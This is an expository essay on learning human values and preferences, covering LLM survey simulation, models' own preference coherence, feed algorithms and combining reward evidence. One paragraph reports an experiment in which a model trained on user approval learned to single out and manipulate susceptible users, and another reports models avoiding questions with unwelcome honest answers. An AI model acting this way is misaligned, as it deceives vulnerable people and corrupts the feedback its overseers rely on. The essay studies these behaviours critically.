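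When a description contains less information, the model may fall back on the country's reputation. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 survey questions as people from 30 European countries. When the models were given only a person's sex, age and year of birth, their country averages had essentially no correlation with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the correlation for a typical question to 0.52, but further personal details brought no consistent improvement. Wang also estimated each country's averages from its neighbours' real answers, without a language model, and these estimates were closer to the true levels than the models' were.

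This is a problem for anyone who treats a corpus as evidence of a country's values. Naming the country may elicit what its people think or what others write about them, and a correct answer doesn't show which. People often agree on what Italians or Swedes are like, but research on national character has found that such beliefs don't match the average personality of the people described.

Larger models may do better than the two that Wang tested, but they still need to be compared with a simple baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses an American survey of attitudes and a 63-country survey of values, and finds that language models predict individuals' answers no better than simple methods based on demographic data.

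A model's estimates of one person's preferences may also conflict. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay \$20 more for hotel A than for hotel B, and \$30 more for B than for hotel C. If fixed dollar values explain her preferences, she should pay \$50 more for A than for C. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' estimates add up in this way and finds that they don't. At least one of the conflicting estimates must therefore be wrong, although estimates that add up could be wrong too.

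### What models prefer

In all these tests, a model estimates what people think. Researchers have also studied what models themselves prefer. A preference here means only a tendency to choose one thing over another, so whether a model has feelings is a separate question.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

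Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If *x* and *y* have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer of the circular preferences that a consistent shopper must avoid. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems of their own. They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many American lives a model would trade for one Japanese life, and found that models valued lives in different countries unequally.

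Models trained on text by people who disagree with one another have surprisingly orderly preferences. Smart and colleagues suggest that the models may behave as if they had a single utility function because developers train them with methods that assume one.

The exchange rates are much less stable than the overall rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put similar choices inside everyday tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Across five models and 50 outcomes, the overall rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving a life generally ranked above receiving money, which ranked above debt. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money worth as much as one life typically varied by a factor of about 1.9.

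Some of the largest changes may come from dividing by a utility close to zero, which makes any ratio unstable, but this is less likely to explain the typical change. When Trhlik and colleagues had one model rank countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rephrasing the question did so in only 10%. A claim that a model values one nationality's lives at some multiple of another's therefore needs to specify the task.

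Another test varies the options. If a model would rather save 10 people than receive a certain sum, it should also choose saving 100 people over that sum. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses similar checks and finds models substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested. A utility function can also fit a model's answers but be a poor guide to its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities that correctly predict 94% of choices left out of the fitting, but reports a gap between those utilities and what the models do.

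All these choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which is closer to what economists mean by revealed preference. More capable models were again more consistent. Models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's scores, models would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. If this tendency comes from training on human comparisons, raters who preferred pleasant answers may have caused it, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

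They also found preferences that are hard to explain by training, such as a dislike of tasks about real estate. So the people who wrote a model's corpus don't necessarily share its preferences. To trace a preference to its source, researchers have to change the text and see whether the preference changes too. Shangbin Feng and colleagues did this in 2023 by further training small language models on left-wing or right-wing news and forum posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally shifted slightly toward the politics of the new text. This shows that a corpus can affect a model's values, but that a modest addition doesn't easily displace what the model learned earlier.

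### Whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences

A perfect record of people's preferences would not settle whether an AI system should try to satisfy them, though most alignment research seems to assume that it should. Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the 94 papers they reviewed never defined values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Their method probably overstates how common this is, because they collected papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback. Researchers who approach values differently had less reason to cite those works.

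Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the assumption that a utility function can represent a person's preferences. A utility function puts everything a person cares about on one scale, but people may have no such scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying home to care for her father. If she valued the two equally, an extra \$500 in salary would make her take the job. If she still can't decide, she neither prefers one option nor values them equally, so no single pair of numbers describes her preferences.

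People also derive many of their preferences from reasons, and may change their minds when the reasons change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For example, an AI doctor might refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a cold, however much the patient wanted them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. One example is an app that treats hours of scrolling as evidence that a user wants to scroll, when she actually wants connection with other people. The paper also criticizes the written principles that some developers now give their models. A model has to interpret a principle such as "be fair" in each case, and its interpretation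 may differ from what the people who wrote the principle intended.

Defenders of preferences can reply that economists have already dealt with cases like scrolling. Bernheim and Rangel's method excludes choices made under distorting conditions, and other methods are based on what a person would want with full information or which desires she would like to have. Edelman and colleagues answer that every such method relies on a judgement from outside the preferences, such as which conditions count as distorting.

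That is true, but thick models need such judgements too. Someone has to decide that connection is a real value and scrolling is only a habit. A user who enjoys scrolling may resent that decision, just as Sugden resists collective judgements about what people have reason to desire. Role-based standards also depend partly on preferences, because somebody has to ask people which standards they would agree to or let them vote, and voting is a form of choice. Standards can also conflict. If a hospital has one bed and two patients who are each entitled to it, its AI system needs some way to weigh their claims.

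Thick models are also mostly theoretical so far, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, while developers can already collect comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure everything on one scale. Their argument against making preferences the goal of a general assistant seems persuasive, but it doesn't rule out using preferences as evidence. For example, the patient's wish for antibiotics is still a reason to ask what is worrying him.

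### When AI changes the evidence

A model trained on text from 2015 learned almost entirely from human writing. Later corpora also contain text written by models, so part of their evidence about human values comes from earlier models' attempts to learn those values.

Suppose people's views on some question have a standard deviation of 2, and a model writes about it with the same average view but 60% less variation, or 0.8. (This is as large as the biggest reduction in Powdthavee's tests, although models may vary more when they write freely.) If half of the next corpus comes from the model, its standard deviation is

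√(0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.52.

A new model that narrows this corpus by the same proportion will write with a standard deviation of about 0.61. If people keep writing half of every corpus, the standard deviation of the corpus settles at about 1.5. If each model learns only from the one before, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.8 to 0.32 and keeps shrinking. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2024, finding that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost the rarer kinds of text first. Evidence about people with unusual values would therefore disappear first.

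Models are also replacing people as raters. Smart and colleagues describe a trend, driven by the slowness and expense of human raters, towards training on artificial comparisons, in which one model judges another's answers. If both models learned from similar text, the judge may share the faults it is supposed to find. Surveys could provide an independent check, but Wang cites research in which AI agents passed as human respondents and got through the usual quality controls.

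Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that if a system helps to create the wants it then satisfies, people's choices are no longer independent evidence of their welfare. Suppose a subscriber to a video service rates her enjoyment of documentaries at 6 out of 10 each month and gossip at 4. A year of documentaries would give her 6 × 12 = 72 points. But if the service shows her gossip for a month, she gets used to it and starts to enjoy it at 9. A year of gossip then gives her 4 + 9 × 11 = 103 points, although by her original tastes it would have been worth only 4 × 12 = 48. A system that maximises her total enjoyment will therefore show her gossip.

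People often come to like things they didn't like at first, such as olives or opera, and are glad they did, so it isn't obvious which of their tastes should count. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. Each definition either encouraged the AI system to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be useful.

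Later that year, Carroll and other researchers tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. In conversations with simulated users, the model learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them and treated everyone else normally. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens to real people, but it does show why average approval is a poor safeguard, since 98% of the ratings could come from people the model treated well and the rest from people it manipulated into approving.

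## Combining outcomes with choices and self-reports, and testing the result

People's choices may be poor evidence of what is good for them. An observer can check choices and outcomes against what people report about their own lives, though the answers may differ. In *Using Happiness Surveys to Value Intangibles*, van Praag and Baarsma (2005) surveyed people living within 50 kilometres of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998. They found no clear relationship between aircraft noise and what residents paid for housing, so housing costs alone would suggest that the noise did residents no harm. But people who were more bothered by aircraft were less satisfied with their lives.

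The housing market explains why both findings could be true. About 70% of homes in the area were social housing, rents were controlled, and the wait for a social home was about eight and a half years. A tenant who hated the planes might still stay, because leaving meant giving up a cheap flat and joining the queue again.

### The cost that rents leave out

If people could move freely, noisy homes would have to be cheap enough to make their residents as satisfied as people with the same income in quiet homes. If the residents are still less satisfied, the lower rent has not fully compensated them. Van Praag and Baarsma therefore add the two amounts:

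total cost of noise = reduction in housing costs + extra income needed to close the remaining gap in satisfaction.

Suppose a flat under a flight path rents for 600 a year less than an identical quiet one. Its tenants are still less satisfied than people in quiet flats with the same income before rent, and would need another 400 a year to close the gap. The noise therefore costs them 600 + 400 = 1,000 a year. If an economist instead compares people with the same income after rent, the satisfaction gap is already worth 1,000, and adding the rent discount would count 600 of it twice.

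The researchers measured satisfaction by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 1, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Compensation for noise was a heated political issue, and people might have exaggerated if asked what quiet was worth to them. The researchers therefore presented the survey as being about health, well-being and living conditions, and listed aircraft among several sources of noise.

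They measured noise in Kosten units, a Dutch scale that combines the loudness of flights with their number and timing. In their estimates, if noise rises from *N*₀ to *N*₁, a household without soundproofing needs its income multiplied by

(*N*₁ ÷ *N*₀)^0.0546

to remain equally satisfied. For a rise from 20 to 30 units, this is about 1.022, so a household with €1,500 a month would need another €33.60. With soundproofing it would need only €11.55. Soundproofing is therefore worth about €22 a month to this household, or about €5,300 as a single payment at an interest rate of 5%. Compensating every household for noise above 20 units would cost about €100 million a year, or €2.73 per airport passenger.

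These figures are uncertain because measured noise had no significant effect on satisfaction by itself. The effect appeared only when the researchers used perceived noise, which they estimated partly from how often people said that aircraft disturbed them. Unhappy people may complain more about everything, which would make noise seem more harmful than it is. Adaptation could cause the opposite error, since people who have got used to the planes may report being satisfied, like the families in Latin America who got used to their new houses.

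The lack of a price effect is also doubtful. Housing costs in the study were rents and mortgage payments, which depended mainly on how long ago people had moved in. *Geluidsnormen voor Schiphol*, a study by the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, instead used house prices around the airport to estimate the benefits of reducing noise. It found that a reduction of slightly less than 3 decibels would be best for society. This implies that house prices did respond to noise, because otherwise the estimated benefit would have been zero. So a recent buyer may have received a discount for the noise while a long-standing tenant next door received none.

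### Choosing one thing and expecting to be happier with another

The life-satisfaction method assumes that people would trade quiet for income at the rate at which the two affect their satisfaction. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested a similar assumption on about 2,700 Americans. In one question, they asked people whether they would choose a job that paid \$80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep or one that paid \$140,000 and allowed 6, and which job they thought would give them a happier life.

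Across all the questions, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements were mostly in one direction. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, 12% would take the better-paid job although they expected to be happier with more sleep, while only 1% would do the reverse. Among students at Cornell University, the figures were 23% and 1%. The researchers also asked students to choose between an apple and an orange, where happiness should be almost the only consideration. Those answers disagreed only 5% of the time, in no clear direction, which suggests that the larger gaps did not come only from careless answers.

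In all seven questions that involved more money, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Life-satisfaction studies may therefore overstate what people would pay for quiet. Suppose rents are frozen and the gap in life satisfaction alone implies that noise costs a tenant 1,000 a year. If extra income counts for twice as much in her choices as in her satisfaction, and noise counts equally in both, she would pay only 500 to avoid the noise.

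Neither figure is obviously the right one. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped explain choices. Someone who takes a dull job to support her parents hasn't made a mistake, but someone who overestimates what a higher salary will do for her may have. The choices were also hypothetical. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn't Everything*, members of the same team discuss their later study of real decisions, which compared medical students' choices of hospital residency with the happiness the students expected.

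Economists can also combine the two kinds of evidence by using each for a different purpose. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes valuing the feelings that options produce. To do this, economists would measure the feelings with self-reports and use choices to find out how much those feelings matter to people.

### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicting what users will click on, share or reply to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared such rankings with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. For each post, they asked the user whether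 they wanted to see posts like it.

Users rated the posts the algorithm chose only slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose the posts. A company that looked only at time spent would conclude that the ranking suited its users.

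Ranking posts by what users say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so a larger pool might have included more civil posts from political opponents.

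The list of accounts someone follows is an outcome accumulated over years of small decisions, and it seems to match people's values better than the feed algorithm's selection of posts does. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about values such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify these values in posts. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the user's own values. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15.

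Replies may explain part of the difference, because people reply to things they object to. Democrats tended to like posts that matched their values but reply to posts that slightly conflicted with them. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts like the one that angered them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. The mismatch was also much smaller for Republicans, and in a second study the algorithm's selection slightly matched their values.

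### Several kinds of evidence about one reward function

An observer needs a way to combine a user's list of accounts, her replies and her survey answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats every kind of evidence as a choice that depends on the same reward function. Interpreting a choice requires knowing what else the person could have done.

| Evidence | What the person did | What she could have done instead |
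|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guided the robot along a path | Guided it along any other path |
| Comparison | Picked one of two routes | Picked the other |
| Correction | Pushed the robot's arm | Pushed it differently or left it alone |
| Switching off | Pressed the off switch | Let the robot carry on |
| State of the world | Left the room in this state | Left it in another state |

The program also has to translate each act into something the reward function can score. For example, it treats switching the robot off as a sign that the person would rather the robot stayed where it was than finished what it was doing. It calculates each act's probability with the same kind of formula that RLSP uses for Alice's actions, but adds a number β that measures how closely the person's choices follow her reward, with β = 0 meaning that she chooses at random.

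If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know the reward function, the program multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether Alice minds it crossing her rug. It shows her two routes and she picks the one that goes round the rug, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she minds and 0.4 if she doesn't. The rug is also spotless, although it lies on the way to the kitchen, which has probability 0.6 if she minds and 0.2 if she doesn't. The two observations together have probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she minds and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if she doesn't, so the robot should be 86% confident that she minds. Her choice of route alone would have made it 67% confident, and the spotless rug alone 75%.

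Different kinds of evidence are also useful at different stages. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove that, under their assumptions, a robot learns most efficiently by watching demonstrations before it asks people to compare options. A demonstration gives a rough idea of everything the person cares about. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, but it can settle a specific doubt. People must also be able to answer the question. For example, few passengers could say whether they would rather merge onto a motorway at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour.

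Similarly, an economist can begin with rents and buildings, which already exist, then ask residents about whatever those leave unclear.

### Shared errors and wrong models

Multiplying probabilities makes an observer too confident if the sources share an error. Suppose aircraft noise slowly damages residents' hearts, but nobody has noticed. An economist finds that homes under the flight path cost no less than others and that their residents are no less satisfied. She thinks each finding is four times as likely if people care little about the risk as if they care a lot. Starting from even odds, she multiplies 4 by 4 and becomes 94% confident that they care little. But people who don't know about a risk can't respond to it, however much they value their health. Each finding is therefore equally likely whether they care a little or a lot, and she should still be 50% confident. More data on housing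 costs and satisfaction wouldn't help her, but a medical study might.

Sources of evidence can also depend on each other because people choose how to express themselves. Someone may switch off a robot over a small problem if the off switch is her only way to correct it. If she could have nudged its arm instead, switching it off probably means she objected to the whole plan. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* finds in simulations that a program can learn more by taking into account which kind of feedback a person chose.

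A wrong model of one source causes a different problem. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice tells her digital assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest that she prefers cheap ones. Suppose the assistant starts by assigning equal probability to three possibilities.

| What Alice wants | From her request alone | From her bookings alone | Multiplied together | Allowing for a useless source |
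|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest flight | 0.1% | 94.9% | 22% | 45% |
| A compromise | 5% | 5% | 57% | 9% |
| The shortest flight | 94.9% | 0.1% | 22% | 45% |

If the assistant multiplies the probabilities, it will conclude that she most likely wants a compromise, even though each source alone made that unlikely. She may want one, but an employer with a strict budget may have chosen her earlier flights, which would then be weak evidence of her taste. In the last column, each source has a 10% chance of containing no information, which gives the assistant good reason to ask her before it books anything.

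Krasheninnikov and colleagues also recommend that the assistant remain uncertain, by considering a range of reward functions, avoiding actions that would rule out satisfying any of them, and asking for more information. Their method looks for reward functions that would produce behaviour between what each of the two sources would produce alone. When the sources agree, an assistant that trusts their agreement can act without asking about every detail, but it will also copy any error they share. The researchers tested the method only in a simple simulated environment.

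Shah and colleagues also tried using a robot's instructions as its initial belief about what Alice wanted, instead of adding them to the reward it had inferred from a room. The two methods performed about equally well, and neither removed the conflict.

### Whether to keep a street market

Suppose a city council must decide whether to renew the licence of a Saturday street market that has run for sixty years. The market has 2,000 regular shoppers, many of whom walk past a supermarket to reach it. The council's economist uses the extra distance they walk to estimate that the market is worth 90 a year to each regular shopper, or 180,000 in total.

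The market is also noisy, and 400 households live on the street. They pay 200 a year less in rent than households in similar flats round the corner, but are still less satisfied than households there with the same income, by an amount worth another 100 a year. The method used at Schiphol adds these two amounts, so the market costs each household 300 a year, or 120,000 in total. Keeping the market seems to do 60,000 a year more good than harm.

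The economist should first check whether her model can predict data that she didn't use to build it. The eight weeks when roadworks closed the market are a better test than ordinary Saturdays, which are all very similar. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes a robot arm for which many reward functions worked well in two settings but produced very different movements in two new ones. Suppose the economist's model predicts that 500 shoppers went to another market across town during the closure, and 480 did. This is good evidence that the model describes their behaviour. But if shoppers wrongly believe that markets are cheap, they would believe it about the other market too, so the model could predict where they went even if it didn't account for their mistake.

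She should then look for independent sources. A petition with 3,000 signatures and forty letters to the local paper both support the market, but if the stallholders organised them, she should treat them as one source. The rents and the satisfaction survey are more independent, since one comes from landlords' records and the other from tenants' answers. Both could still miss harm from the stalls' diesel generators, so the council should also measure air quality.

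Next, she should vary her assumptions about why the market has lasted. If the council has always renewed the market's licence automatically, its sixty years of survival are weak evidence that people want it. Full stalls are also weak evidence if traders sign ten-year contracts, because today's full stalls may reflect demand from a decade ago. If traders rent by the month and others are waiting for a place, full stalls are much better evidence that the market still attracts customers.

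She should also try other assumptions about people's mistakes. If shoppers overestimate how much they save, the market may be worth only 50 a year to each of them. And if income counts for a fifth more in tenants' choices than in their satisfaction, they would pay only 250 each to avoid the noise. The yearly net benefit of keeping the market is then:

| | Shoppers know the prices | Shoppers overestimate their savings |
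|---|---|---|
| Noise costs each household 300 | +60,000 | −20,000 |
| Noise costs each household 250 | +80,000 | 0 |

The decision depends much more on what shoppers believe than on how she values noise, so she should ask the shoppers. Her staff could show them what the same basket costs at the supermarket, then count how many still come a month later. If most do, and say they come for the fish and to meet friends, the lower estimate might rise from 50 to 80 a year. The shoppers would then gain at least 160,000, which is more than the noise costs on either assumption.

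The council should also ask people who don't use the market, because answers can depend on the respondent's own life. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier and healthier lives. Happier people were more likely to choose the happier lives, and healthier people the healthier ones. A survey of only shoppers would give too little weight to sleep. The council may also want to count a gain to a poor shopper for more than its money value, and do the same for the tenants' losses if they are poor too.

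This evidence supports keeping the market, but not necessarily on this street. Suppose the council could move it to a square two streets away. One reasonable model predicts that nearly all the shoppers would follow, while another predicts that half would stop coming. The sixty years of trading and eight weeks of roadworks can't show which is right, because the market has never been in the square. The council should renew the licence for one year instead of ten, leaving that question open.

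Closing the market now would be hard to reverse, because the traders would find work elsewhere, but another year of noise costs the tenants at least 100,000. The council could use part of that year to hold the market in the square for three months and count the shoppers. It could also offer the tenants soundproofing, which would help them if the market came back.
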